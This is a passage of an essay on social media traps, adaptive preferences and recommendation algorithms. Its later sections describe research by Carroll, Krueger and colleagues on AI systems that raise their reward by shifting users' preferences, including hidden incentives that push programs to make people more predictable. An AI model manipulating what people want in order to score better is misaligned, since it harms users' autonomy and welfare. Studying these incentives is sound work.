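The study included navigation apps to check whether students would pay to get rid of any app when asked this way. They would not, because the average for Maps stayed positive. It did fall by $32 between the first question and the last, perhaps because some students dislike large technology companies or other people's phone habits. Instagram's average fell by $53. If the same dislikes explain $32 of that, only about $21 is left for the fear of missing out and anything else specific to Instagram, which would not be enough to push its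 average below zero. Bursztyn and colleagues also asked users who would prefer a world without the platform why they stayed. Among these users, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok mentioned missing out or something similar. A third of those on TikTok mentioned addiction, which is closer to the problem of the smoker who wants to stop wanting cigarettes.

The sample was unusual. All the participants were students, and most were women. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, which meant sharing their account names and screenshots of their phone use. Those who refused probably liked the platforms more. On Instagram, 39% of them said they would prefer a world without it, compared with 57% of those who took part. The mass deactivation never happened, because the researchers didn't recruit enough people at any university. They acknowledged that their instructions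 came close to deception by suggesting that the deactivation was likely. Students in the Instagram study put the chance of it at 45% on average, so most didn't treat the question as purely imaginary.

On a separate survey question, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without it, though 60% would pay to switch it off on campus. For Instagram, 57% preferred a world without it and 46% would pay. The payment question was about a four-week break at one university, with money at stake, while the survey question was about the platform disappearing everywhere for good. A TikTok user might welcome a month off without wanting to lose a source of entertainment forever. On Instagram, students estimated that 40% of their mutual friends were not fellow college students, so they would still miss out on a lot if only their campus shut it down. That would explain both differences,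 but the experiment didn't test it.

### Use without approval

The students' answers are strong evidence against the common inference that people who keep using something must think life is better with it. A recommendation algorithm that uses time on the app as a sign of satisfaction is based on the same inference.

Bursztyn and colleagues' results are not evidence that TikTok changed what anyone wants. In the student example, the app changes her options but not her preferences, so she would rank the three situations the same way before and after it arrived. The same is true of the waltz lovers who learn the fast dance. In Bowles's model of taste, by contrast, newcomers acquire the popular preference itself. To find out whether that had happened on a campus, researchers would need to follow students' preferences over time, but Bursztyn and colleagues questioned each student only once.

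The results are evidence against one form of erosion, in which people lose the ability to say which of two situations is better. Students can compare a campus with TikTok to one without it and put a price on the difference, but they lack a way to act on that judgment together. The standard on a campus may still have changed if standards depend on what people expect of one another, as Bicchieri argues of norms. Students may expect everyone to have seen last night's videos and tease those who haven't, even though many of them wish that nobody watched the videos.

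### Ways out of a trap

A company can increase demand for its platform by making life worse for people who aren't on it. For example, TikTok hides comments and X hides full threads from people without an account. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) want regulators to look closely at such features, and to consider changing the number and kind of notifications apps send by default. This fits their evidence better than their other proposals do, because it deals with the harm to non-users and leaves the rest of the platform alone. It would be hard to enforce, though, since a lively comment section both rewards members and excludes everyone else.

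Bursztyn and colleagues also discuss a tax on social media use, which would drive some people off the platforms. That would help non-users but leave the remaining users with fewer people to talk to. Judging by the students' answers, even a tax high enough to end all use would be an improvement on average, though the researchers consider that unrealistic and probably undesirable. The case for taxing Instagram is weak anyway, because its average was so close to zero.

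They see traps as a further reason for limits on children's use, such as Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s, although everyone in their main sample was at least 18. They are more doubtful about broad restrictions on adults, many of whom benefit from the platforms. They also don't think breaking up large platforms would necessarily help.

Another proposal is for groups to agree to stay off social media together, perhaps at certain hours. Some of the researchers founded a company, Nomo, that organises this, so they have a financial interest in the idea. In their own data, students still wanted $39 to leave TikTok when the other participants had been asked to leave too, perhaps partly because the rest of the world would still be posting. Many students on a campus that had agreed to give up TikTok would therefore want to sneak back, whereas no dancer in the town would gain by going back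 alone if everyone had switched to the waltz. So an agreement probably needs enforcement, which a school can provide and a group of friends usually can't. By early 2026, 34 American states restricted or prohibited phones in schools.

### Do AI assistants have similar network effects?

A chatbot can answer a question just as well if nobody else on campus uses it, so in that respect it is more like a navigation app than like Instagram. It may still have increasing returns through what Arthur described as learning by using. Developers learn from how people use a product and improve the next version, so a popular assistant can get further ahead. This could leave most people with the same assistant, but it wouldn't trap them, because improving the assistant for its users doesn't by itself make non-users worse off.

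Individual choices could add up to a standard that few people wanted when people are compared with one another. Suppose that most applicants for a job start polishing their letters with a chatbot. A plain letter that would once have seemed good may now look careless, so an applicant who would rather everyone wrote their own letters uses the chatbot too. The change in a shared standard, employers' idea of a careful letter, harms applicants who don't use the chatbot. Status goods seem to work in a similar way, as Veblen would have expected. In a survey of 500 Americans, Bursztyn and colleagues found that 44% of people who owned luxury brands would prefer a world without those brands.

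Researchers could test this by asking students the campus questions about chatbots: how much they would need to be paid to give up their chatbot for four weeks if no one else did, and how much they would need to be paid, or would pay, for everyone on their course to give theirs up too. A lower figure for the whole course would not by itself show that other people's use was the problem, since the figure fell by $32 even for Maps.

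## Can we say that life got better if our preferences changed on the way?

Students who would pay to rid their campus of TikTok are comparing two situations using the preferences they already have. The comparison is harder if the preferences change too, as when people in the imaginary town give up waltzes and come to prefer fast songs.

Economists usually judge an economy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, but the economy may also shape those preferences. *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker, 2013) compares this problem to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table's length. Von Weizsäcker thought this problem was why economists such as Stigler and Becker had clung to the assumption that tastes are fixed. But a rod that changes length can still be useful to someone who knows how it changes, so he looked for a rule of preference change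 that would let people say that life had improved.

### Improvement one step at a time

People who live in the same conditions for long enough get used to them. Von Weizsäcker calls the preferences they end up with induced preferences. Here x stands for the conditions, such as the music someone hears in a month, and ρ(x) stands for the preferences that x induces.

Status-quo-adapting preferences follow one main rule. If someone who is used to x would rather have y, they will still prefer y to x once they are used to y. In symbols,

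if y ≻ x under ρ(x), then y ≻ x under ρ(y)

where y ≻ x means that the person prefers y to x. For example, someone in Berlin who would rather live in Paris will not wish themselves back in Berlin after settling in Paris. The rule allows for people who prefer whichever city they live in, and for people whose preferences never change. It excludes people who always want to be somewhere else. Von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, calls preferences like theirs "anti-adaptive". Such people could move back and forth between Berlin and Paris all their lives, and every move would seem an improvement.

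An improvement sequence is a series of steps in which a person prefers each new situation to the previous one, judging by the preferences that the previous one induced. No single step requires anyone to weigh old preferences against new ones, but von Weizsäcker needs a further assumption to judge the whole series. His Improvement Axiom holds that people offered a choice between an improvement sequence and staying where they are will choose the sequence, even though they know their preferences will change on the way. The axiom applies only if they expect that such sequences never lead back to the start.

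### Improvements that run in a circle

That expectation can be wrong. Suppose a listener can spend Saturday nights on waltzes, fast songs or ballads, and regularly listening to any one of them makes one of the others look attractive.

| Used to | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waltzes | Fast songs | Waltzes | Ballads |
| Fast songs | Ballads | Fast songs | Waltzes |
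| Ballads | Waltzes | Ballads | Fast songs |

A listener who is used to waltzes switches to fast songs, then to ballads, and then back to waltzes. Each switch is an improvement by the listener's preferences at the time. If the listener pays a dollar for each switch, they end up with the music they started with and three dollars less.

These preferences are nevertheless status-quo-adapting. After leaving waltzes for fast songs, the listener still prefers fast songs to waltzes, and the same is true of the other two switches. Von Weizsäcker gives this example, with letters in place of songs, to show that the rule alone does not prevent circles.

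*The Normative Co-evolution of the Market Economy and Democracy* (von Weizsäcker, 2017) gives another example, the Grimms' tale *Hans in Luck*. Hans swaps a lump of gold for a horse and keeps swapping, pleased each time, until he has nothing. If someone then gave him another lump of gold, he would be back where he started. Von Weizsäcker thinks most people are not like Hans. If they were, gradual reform would be pointless, because a society could approve of every reform and end up where it began.

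### Improvements that lead somewhere

Circles are impossible in a second example, simplified from one of von Weizsäcker's. A listener gets used to hearing x hours of waltzes and y hours of fast songs a month. The listener then weights the two kinds of music in the proportion √x to √y, and scores any other month by the weighted average of the logarithms of its hours of each kind. Because of the logarithms, an extra hour of waltzes adds less to a month's score the more hours of waltzes the month already has.

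| Month | Score if used to A | Score if used to B | Score if used to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 16 hours of waltzes, 1 of fast songs | 2.22 | 1.76 | 1.39 |
| B: 12 hours of waltzes, 4 of fast songs | 2.27 | 2.08 | 1.94 |
| C: 9 hours of each | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |

Only scores in the same column are comparable, because each column represents different preferences. A listener used to A would refuse C but accept B. Once used to B, they would accept C. Once used to C, they would refuse to go back to A or B. So A, B, C is an improvement sequence, although a jump straight from A to C is not an improvement.

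No improvement sequence leads from C back to A, because every improvement raises the sum √x + √y. That sum is 5 for A, about 5.46 for B and 6 for C. To see why it always rises, suppose a listener used to x and y hours prefers a month with x′ and y′ hours. Multiplying the difference between the two scores by half of √x + √y gives

√x · ln(√x′/√x) + √y · ln(√y′/√y) > 0

The logarithm of a number u is never greater than u − 1, so the left side is at most (√x′ − √x) + (√y′ − √y). Since the left side is positive, this bound must be positive too, so √x′ + √y′ is larger than √x + √y. Every step raises this sum, so no series of steps can lead back to the start.

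The sum therefore ranks all the months regardless of the listener's habits, and it can conflict with what the listener says. Suppose a music service moves someone from C to A against their wishes. Once used to A, they would refuse to go straight back to C, which the company might take as proof that it was right. But the sum has fallen from 6 to 5, and the listener would happily return to C if they went through B first.

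### What the theorems require

Von Weizsäcker proved two general theorems about when such a ranking exists. Theorem 1 is that status-quo-adapting preferences rule out circular improvement sequences if they meet three further conditions:

- Continuity means that a preference for one thing over another survives sufficiently small changes in the two things or in the person's habits.
- Non-satiation means that people always prefer more of everything.
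- Regularity concerns the curve that joins all the combinations of two goods that a person finds equally good. If the person's preferences change, the old and new curves through any given combination must either be identical or meet nowhere else.

With more than two goods, regularity also requires that if an improvement sequence leads from x to z by way of y, another leads from x to z by way of some mixture of x and z. The circle of waltzes, fast songs and ballads does not contradict the theorem, because it has only three separate options and no mixtures of them.

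The theorem is easiest to understand if we assume that happiness is measurable and that people are happiest with any given situation once they are used to it. Accepting an improvement then makes them happier, and getting used to it never makes them less happy. They can't return to where they started, because they would have to be both happier than they were at the start and exactly as happy. The full proof is much longer because it doesn't assume that happiness is measurable.

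Theorem 2 runs in the other direction. Suppose that improvement sequences never go in a circle, that preferences are continuous and non-satiated, and that a person with a given budget always ends up choosing the same things, whatever they preferred at first. Then their preferences must be status-quo-adapting, and a fixed ranking V exists such that

V(y) > V(x) exactly when an improvement sequence leads from x to y

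In the example with the two kinds of music, V is √x + √y. These versions of the theorems assume that preferences catch up with each change after one period. When preferences change continuously, von Weizsäcker's proof of Theorem 1 also assumes that getting used to a situation never makes it less satisfying, even temporarily.

Where V exists, people can use it to rank their lives before and after a change, even if their old and new preferences disagree. But V represents only which situations people can reach by steps they approve of. To conclude that those situations are better, we also need the Improvement Axiom or something like it.

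In *Freedom and Adaptive Preferences* (2024), von Weizsäcker argues that the experimental findings against fixed preferences are consistent with preferences that adapt to the status quo. There is plenty of evidence that people form habits, but it doesn't establish the other conditions, and the three-song circle shows that a fondness for the familiar isn't enough without them. Those conditions also suit goods better than values. Someone who wouldn't lie for any amount of money violates continuity, and it is hard to say what "more of everything" would mean for a town's standards of good music.

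### How people get stuck

The condition that first preferences make no difference in the end is hard to meet. If habits are strong enough, the same income can support two ways of life, and where a person ends up depends on where they started. Von Weizsäcker describes someone who has settled into one way of life although the other ranks higher on V. They stay because every small change they can afford looks worse. They are at a local optimum, like a walker on a low hill who would have to go down before climbing a higher one.

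An improvement sequence to the better life exists, but its early steps cost more than the person can spend. In theory they could borrow the money and repay it later, but they probably don't know that the better life is there, and people who have disliked every small change rarely try a large one. For example, the British, Germans and Swiss each strongly prefer their own way of paying for health care. Von Weizsäcker suspects that the three systems are not equally good. If so, at least one country could do better by switching to another's system. People can get stuck in this way through their own habits alone, unlike Arthur's dancers, who were stuck because of other people's choices.

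A company can profit from keeping people at a worse local optimum. Von Weizsäcker sees no reason why the preferences people had before an advertisement should be truer than those they have afterwards, so he rejects the old view that persuasive advertising distorts "true" preferences. He suggests asking whether the advertising keeps people at a worse local optimum when they would otherwise have reached a better one. Cigarette advertising might fail this test if it made someone a smoker, because the smoker may lack the willpower to take the steps towards quitting. The same question applies to a music service that keeps a listener on the same forty songs.

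### Objections to the ranking

The economist Christoph Vanberg, in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty* (2014), accepts that preferences often favour what people are used to, but doubts the Improvement Axiom. The axiom is plausible for someone learning to enjoy the piano, but much less so for alcohol or tobacco. A person might refuse a first cigarette because they expect to want the second one more.

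Vanberg also notices that the axiom introduces a new kind of preference. In the rest of the theory people compare situations, such as months A and C, but in the axiom they compare whole series of situations. Someone may prefer going through A, B and C to staying at A without thinking that C is better than A, for example because they enjoy the variety.

Vanberg also objects that officials could use the ranking to justify coercion. A listener used to A would refuse C, but an official who trusted V might call this a mistake and impose C, as a parent might force a child to play the piano. Imposing C would conflict with von Weizsäcker's own view that a choice is legitimate simply because the person made it. Anyone who holds that view can let people choose for themselves, whether or not a single correct ranking exists.

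The theorems don't require anyone to impose anything, and von Weizsäcker wants societies to improve by small steps, but the objection applies to small steps too. The listener who goes from A to B to C agrees to each step, but nobody asks whether they want to end up at C. A music service could steer them there just by offering B first.

### When someone else controls the change

The theorems assume that people's preferences depend only on what they themselves have consumed. A system with its own aims can break this assumption. Two listeners might hear exactly the same music, one with a chatbot that praises it and the other with a chatbot that mocks it, and come away with different preferences. The music alone would then not determine their preferences. A system that could change tastes this way might also lead a listener round the circle of waltzes, fast songs and ballads, and its owner could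 charge for every switch.

Von Weizsäcker extended the theory to one kind of outside influence, imitation. In the simple case he worked out, one person's taste moves towards another's, and the imitator's preferences are status-quo-adapting. But he assumed either that several people compete to be imitated, or that the person imitated has no interest in manipulating the imitator. If neither is true, he thought the state might have reason to intervene even if nobody is going in circles. So the absence of circles does not prove that an influence is harmless.

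More generally, von Weizsäcker thought that adults' preferences are a legitimate measure of their welfare as long as those preferences are not subject to an "influence monopoly". A recommendation algorithm meets neither of the conditions for imitation if it picks most of what someone hears and reads and its company earns more the longer they stay. A person who consults several chatbots and argues with friends is in a better position. Von Weizsäcker also asked whether complaints about Google and Facebook might come merely from the critics' attachment to what they were used to, and left the question open.

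But competition between influences may not be enough. Scott Halpern and colleagues (2013) asked seriously ill patients to choose between care aimed at comfort and care aimed at prolonging life. 77% chose comfort when the form had it ticked in advance, but only 43% did when longer life was ticked. The researchers then explained what they had done and let the patients change their minds, but only two of the 132 did. All the patients had the same options and eventually the same information. People also need the time and ability to reflect on what is influencing them, and a wider choice can make them rely more on whatever comes first. Competing companies may also push in the same direction if they all profit from pleasing people.

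### Choices that change the chooser

An improvement sequence gives people time to get used to each stage, but some changes, such as having a child, can't be made in stages. The philosopher L. A. Paul wrote about such choices in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people something they could not have learned any other way, such as what durian tastes like. Some change what people care about most. Paul calls an experience transformative if it does both, and gives the example of a chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it and say they love it, but they are judging by preferences they acquired by becoming vampires.

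Decision theorists usually advise people to estimate how good each outcome would be and how likely it is. Paul argues that people facing a transformative choice can't do this by imagining how each life would feel, because they don't know what the new one would be like. Even if they did, they would have to decide whether to judge the new life by their present preferences or by the ones they would acquire. Paul suggests that they ask whether they want to discover the new life and the preferences that would come with it.

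Critics reply that people can learn a good deal from others. Someone thinking of having a child can read research on the happiness of parents, and may have reasons that do not depend on how parenthood feels. The research helps more with the first of Paul's problems than with the second, because parents who say they are glad they had children are reporting what they care about now.

Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposed dealing with the second problem by taking a weighted average of how past, present and future selves rate each option. Suppose a singer in the town can stay with a waltz band or join a fast one. The singer's past self rates staying at 8 and joining at 2, and the present self rates them at 7 and 4. The future self will rate staying at 7 if the singer stays, or joining at 9 if the singer joins. With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for the past, present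 and future selves, staying scores 7.2 and joining scores 5.1. With weights of 0, 0.3 and 0.7, joining scores higher, by 7.5 to 7.

Pettigrew leaves people considerable freedom to set the weights. He thinks past selves deserve some weight partly because they made sacrifices that benefit present selves. The method also needs a common scale on which a rating of 9 means the same to each self, and it is debatable whether one exists.

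Giving weight to future selves makes manipulation possible. If a bandleader could make the singer's future self adore the fast band and rate the new life at 20, joining would score 8.4 even with the first set of weights. The singer would then have a reason to join because the bandleader had made sure the singer would be pleased about it.

### AI systems that can change what people want

Engineers face the same difficulty when they give an AI system a goal. They often use a Markov decision process, a model in which a system repeatedly observes a situation, takes an action and receives a reward. A reward function sets the reward for each situation and action, and it normally stays fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024), removes that restriction. In its model, a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, a person's reward function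 can change from one step to the next, and the system's actions can influence how it changes.

Suppose a music service plans ten weeks of music for a listener who now gives a week of waltzes 6 points and a week of catchy jingles 2. One week of jingles would change the listener's taste, and from then on they would give jingles 10 points and waltzes 0. Ten weeks of waltzes would total 60 points. Ten weeks of jingles would total 92, with 2 from the first week and 90 from the other nine. A service that maximises points will therefore play jingles, although the listener wouldn't have chosen them at the start.

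Which plan wins depends on how far ahead the system plans. Waltzes win by 6 to 2 over one week, the plans tie at 12 over two weeks, and jingles win by 22 to 18 over three. A system that plans further ahead has more time to benefit from changing someone's preferences. Experiments are needed to find out whether real recommendation algorithms do this.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that developers might give such a system.

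| Objective | How it scores a plan | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the preferences the person has at each moment | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to please |
| Final reward | By the preferences the person has at the end | Rewards making people approve afterwards |
| Initial reward | By the preferences the person has at the start | Ignores every later change of mind |
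| Natural-shifts reward | By the preferences the person would have had without the system | Gives no credit for welcome changes the system brings about |
| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but only for plans that leave preferences to develop as they would have without the system | Forbids welcome influence as well as unwelcome |
| Myopic reward | By the immediate reward only | Can still change people by accident |
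| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that somebody has picked as the right one | Somebody has to pick it |
| Unambiguous desirability | By every set of preferences the person might have, none of which may rank the plan below having no system | Often leaves the system nothing to do |

The jingles look even better under final reward, because the listener's new taste gives them 100 points over the ten weeks, while a listener who has heard only waltzes gives the waltzes 60. Training a chatbot on ratings from the end of each conversation is similar, since the conversation may have changed what the user thinks a good answer is. By the listener's initial preferences, waltzes win by 60 to 20. But a service that maximized initial preferences would keep playing waltzes to someone who had grown tired of them for reasons unrelated to the service.

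Natural-shifts reward would allow for that, but it requires guessing how the listener would have changed without the service. It also treats that change as the right one, though the listener's friends might have been a worse influence than the service.

A myopic service ignores everything after the first week, so it would play waltzes here. It would play jingles if the listener gave them 7 points in that week, no matter how much the listener might regret the change later.

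Unambiguous desirability is the most cautious objective. Suppose that without the service the listener would hear a radio station that plays equal amounts of waltzes and jingles. The station is worth 4 points a week to someone with the old taste and 5 to someone with the new one. Playing only jingles is worse than the radio by the old taste, and playing only waltzes is worse by the new taste, so under this objective the service should leave the radio on.

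Carroll and colleagues concluded that each of the eight objectives either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious. The example suggests why this is hard to avoid. Suppose the service offers opera instead of jingles, and the listener finds it dull at first but soon loves it. The points could be the same as with the jingles. Any objective that depends only on the points must then allow both changes or block both, although many people would welcome the change with opera and resent the one with jingles. Von Weizsäcker's improvement sequences don't separate the two cases either, because the first week is a loss by the listener's existing preferences in both.

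One way to tell them apart is to ask the listener beforehand. Someone may dislike opera and want to learn to like it, just as a smoker may want to stop wanting cigarettes. If the initial reward function included wishes like these, a service that followed it could teach the listener to like opera without teaching them to like jingles. This would work for changes people can foresee and want, but not for changes like Paul's, whose value people can't judge until they have been through them.

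## Do recommendation algorithms change what people want?

In the example with the jingles, a music service that planned ten weeks ahead scored more points by changing a listener's taste than by satisfying it. Finding out whether real services do this means asking whether their programs would score better if people's preferences changed, whether the programs can change those preferences, and whether they have done so. The answers can differ, since a company may gain from a change it can't bring about, or may change people's tastes by accident and gain nothing.

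### The incentive to change people

Suppose a news site scores its recommendation program by how accurately it predicts which articles readers will click. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out that the program can raise its score by learning more about the readers, as the site intended, or by making the readers easier to predict. Readers' interests might shift towards topics where the program predicts clicks well, or the unpredictable readers might leave.

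If developers train a recommendation program only on the next click, it normally won't learn to change readers, because the benefit comes later. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive "hidden" because changing readers would still raise the program's score, but the training doesn't teach it to do so. They used a game in which a program's reward depends on its current and previous choices to show that a small change in training can lead a program to act on the incentive.

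| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Krueger and colleagues wanted programs that ignored the future, and tested them in a game where a program either cooperates or defects each round. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating adds a full point to the next round's reward. A program that always cooperates earns 0 points a round, while one that always defects loses half a point. Ordinary training produced programs that nearly always defected, as intended. But when the researchers trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, the programs often cooperated, even though each one's own training still rewarded only the current round. Programs that happened to cooperate tended to have better scores, so they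 were more likely to be copied.

Companies could do something similar without noticing. A news site might train its program on individual clicks, test several versions, and keep whichever has the best figures after three months. If one version makes readers more predictable, the site will probably keep it, even if no engineer planned to change its readers.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site whose readers became more interested in any topic the site put at the top of the page, and visited less often if the top article bored them. When the researchers added the copying step, the program's predictions improved faster, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. After a few hundred rounds, the visitors typically all belonged to one type. Much of this happened because other readers had left, though someone who looked only at the clicks might take it for a dramatic change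 of taste. The researchers tried rotating programs between separate groups of readers, so that no program would benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the game but not on the news site.

As in the example with the jingles, the incentive is stronger for a program that plans far ahead. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) note that some tastes are easier to serve than others, perhaps because more material exists for them or because the people who have them respond more strongly. They simulated users whose preferences were represented as directions on a circle. Each item also had a direction, and users got more out of items that pointed the same way as their preferences. All the users started near 130 degrees, but users near 270 degrees chose more consistently, which made them more profitable to serve.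 Users' preferences drifted towards whatever they expected the program to offer.

The researchers scored each program by how much users got out of the items they chose, judged by the users' preferences at the time, by the preferences they started with, and by the "natural" preferences they would have developed if the program had picked items at random.

| What the program maximised | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
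|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run engagement, with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The program that maximised long-run engagement drove users' preferences to one part of the circle and got the most engagement. But the items users chose had slightly negative value when judged by the preferences they started with. The program that maximised immediate engagement had a similar but milder effect, so short-sighted programs may also be harmful.

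The last row of the table tests a remedy. Carroll and colleagues propose that before a company releases a new recommender, it should use records of what people saw and chose to train a model of how their preferences change. It can then simulate the new recommender's effect on them. If the effect is very different from changes the company considers safe, such as the natural ones, it should investigate. The company can also build the comparison into training, by having the program maximise

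r(current preferences) + ν₁ · r(initial preferences) + ν₂ · r(natural preferences)

where r is the engagement as judged by each set of preferences, and ν₁ and ν₂ set the weight of the last two. With equal weights, this kept users much closer to their initial and natural preferences but cost about 30% of the engagement. It worked almost as well when the researchers trained the program on their model's estimates, without access to the simulated users' true preferences.

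Few companies would willingly give up 30% of their engagement. Like natural-shifts reward, the penalty would discourage welcome changes, such as learning to love opera. Carroll and colleagues also designed their simulation so that manipulation is rewarded, just as Krueger and colleagues designed readers who change. The simulations are good evidence that ordinary training can exploit changeable people, but they can't establish how changeable real people are. The incentive is realistic enough. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that interest in training recommenders for long-term engagement had risen sharply, with YouTube and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, among the leaders.

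### How much power does a platform have?

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how far a company can change the people who use its service. Performative power is

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here U is the set of people, and F is the set of changes the company could make to its program. For each person u, z(u) is some fact about them currently, and z_f(u) is what it would be if the company made change f. For each change, the formula averages the distance between z(u) and z_f(u) over everyone, then takes the largest of these averages.

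Suppose three listeners in the imaginary town now hear 2, 4 and 6 hours of jingles a month. Under one new ranking they would hear 5, 4 and 9 hours, an average change of 2 hours. Under another they would hear 2, 10 and 9 hours, an average change of 3 hours. If the music service has no other options, its performative power over jingle listening is 3 hours, the larger of the two averages. An experiment that tries only one new ranking gives a minimum for performative power, because another ranking might have a larger effect.

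A company with a lot of performative power can gain by steering people towards behaviour that is easier to predict or more profitable, while one with little can do no better than learn from the data it already has. In a simple model by Hardt and colleagues, this power is greatest for a monopoly that can treat each person differently, and two firms with interchangeable services can have none. Social media platforms are rarely interchangeable, though, because people who leave can't take their friends with them.

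Investigators choose what z(u) represents. If it represents hours of jingles, a high result shows power over behaviour but doesn't show whether anyone's taste has changed. If it represents survey answers, an experiment can give a lower bound on a platform's power over opinions. *Performative Prediction* (2023) adds that investigators can use the measure to judge what a platform could plausibly do or to quantify the effect of something it has done.

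### Experiments on real feeds

Several research teams have changed what people see on social media and then surveyed them. Nearly all of this work concerns American politics.

During the 2020 US election, academics and Meta researchers ran experiments on Facebook and Instagram, under an agreement that Meta couldn't block the results. In one, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues switched consenting users from the usual algorithm to a feed that showed the newest posts first (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. But after three months, their political knowledge, their views on issues and their hostility to the opposing party had not changed significantly.

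In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 users. They kept the algorithm but, for some users, moved posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups down the feed. Over three months, 36% of what those users saw came from these sources, compared with 54% for everyone else. The researchers found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including ideological extremity and opinions of the candidates. People who saw fewer like-minded posts were more likely to react to the ones they did see. One would expect the opposite if seeing fewer of these posts had made people want them less, though the remaining posts may just have been the most interesting ones.

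A newer experiment suggests that switching off an algorithm is a poor test of the effects it had while on. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, studied 4,965 active American users of X, formerly Twitter, for about seven weeks in 2023. They randomly assigned each person to the algorithmic feed or to a chronological feed of accounts the person followed. About a quarter had already been using the chronological feed. Those in this group who switched to the algorithm used X more and became more conservative on several questions. For example, 25% rather than 20% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. On an index of all the policy and news questions, they moved 0.12 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Party loyalty and hostility between the parties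 did not change.

People who switched the algorithm off, by contrast, did not change their views. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm affects whom people follow. Among people who started with the chronological feed, 12% of those assigned to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who follow such accounts keep seeing posts from them after switching the algorithm off. This would help explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect in people who had probably used the algorithm for years. But people who choose a chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

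The results from X and Facebook conflict less than they seem to. On Facebook, Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. The effects on political attitudes on X were between 0.08 and 0.12, so the Facebook study could have missed effects of that size.

An experiment on X found that showing people more or fewer hostile political posts changed how they felt about the other party. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes the study, which recruited 1,256 users in the summer before the 2024 election. After three days of observation, the researchers reordered the users' feeds for a week, using a language model to identify posts that expressed several antidemocratic or hostile partisan attitudes. People who saw far fewer of these posts felt about 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party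 on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt about 2.5 degrees colder. The true effects could be close to zero or about twice these estimates. Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while they were scrolling, but a survey afterwards did not find this effect.

Neither change to the feed measurably affected how much time people spent on X or how often they liked or shared posts. So, at least over a week, the platform would have had little to gain or lose by changing how much hostility it showed.

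### Opinions, preferences and standards

These experiments show that feeds can change behaviour and, in some cases, political attitudes, but it is harder to say whether they changed preferences. The clearest candidate is the X users' ranking of political issues, because a ranking is a comparison. People who switched to the algorithm were more likely to put issues such as inflation, immigration and crime first. But the researchers measured the ranking only in a survey, so it is unclear whether the change would pass Bowles's test that a new preference should show up in other settings. Someone who reads many posts about rising crime may also come to believe that crime is rising, and give it priority without caring more about safety than before. The study didn't separate this kind of change in belief from a change in preference.

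None of the four experiments measured a shared standard. Piccardi and colleagues came closest, because they classified posts partly by support for undemocratic practices, but their main outcomes were feelings and emotions. To study a standard, researchers would have to ask people what they accept as a good reason for or against a policy, and whether they expect their neighbours to accept it too.

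The experiments could also miss even a large change of this kind, because people in both groups would have picked it up from one another. Researchers could avoid this by changing the feeds of whole towns or campuses, but they would need a great many towns or campuses.

### Do recommenders divide people or make them more alike?

Critics accuse recommendation algorithms of trapping people in separate bubbles and of making everything the same. The evidence for each is mixed.

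Nyhan and colleagues found that the median American Facebook user got 50% of what they saw from like-minded sources and 15% from sources on the other side. Only 21% of users got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources, and political posts made up just 7% of the median user's feed. Most people's feeds lean toward their own side but include other sources, and the algorithm may not be responsible for much of that lean, since people mostly befriend people like themselves.

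X's algorithm favoured posts that were already popular. The median post in the algorithmic feed had 933 likes, compared with 40 in the chronological feed. The algorithm also showed both Democrats and Republicans more posts by political activists on their own side, while the share of posts from news organisations fell from 27% to 11%. So people may increasingly see the same kind of post, a very popular one, while Democrats and Republicans see different activists. Like counts don't show how much people's feeds overlap, because a post can be very popular with one party and unknown to the other.

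A recommender that studies each person separately could still make people's choices more alike. *Temperature Zero for Culture* (Leek, 2026) offers an explanation. Developers often train recommenders to minimize error, and when a recommender is unsure about someone, the safest guess is close to the average of similar people.

Suppose half the listeners in the town rate waltzes 9 and fast songs 1, and the other half do the reverse. Everyone rates ballads 6. The service knows nothing about a new listener, so it expects a rating of 5 for waltzes, 5 for fast songs and 6 for ballads. It plays ballads, which are nobody's favourite. Now suppose the listener looks up a waltz and rates it 9. If the service has n of a listener's own ratings for a kind of music, it might estimate

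n/(n + 4) × the listener's average + 4/(n + 4) × the town's average

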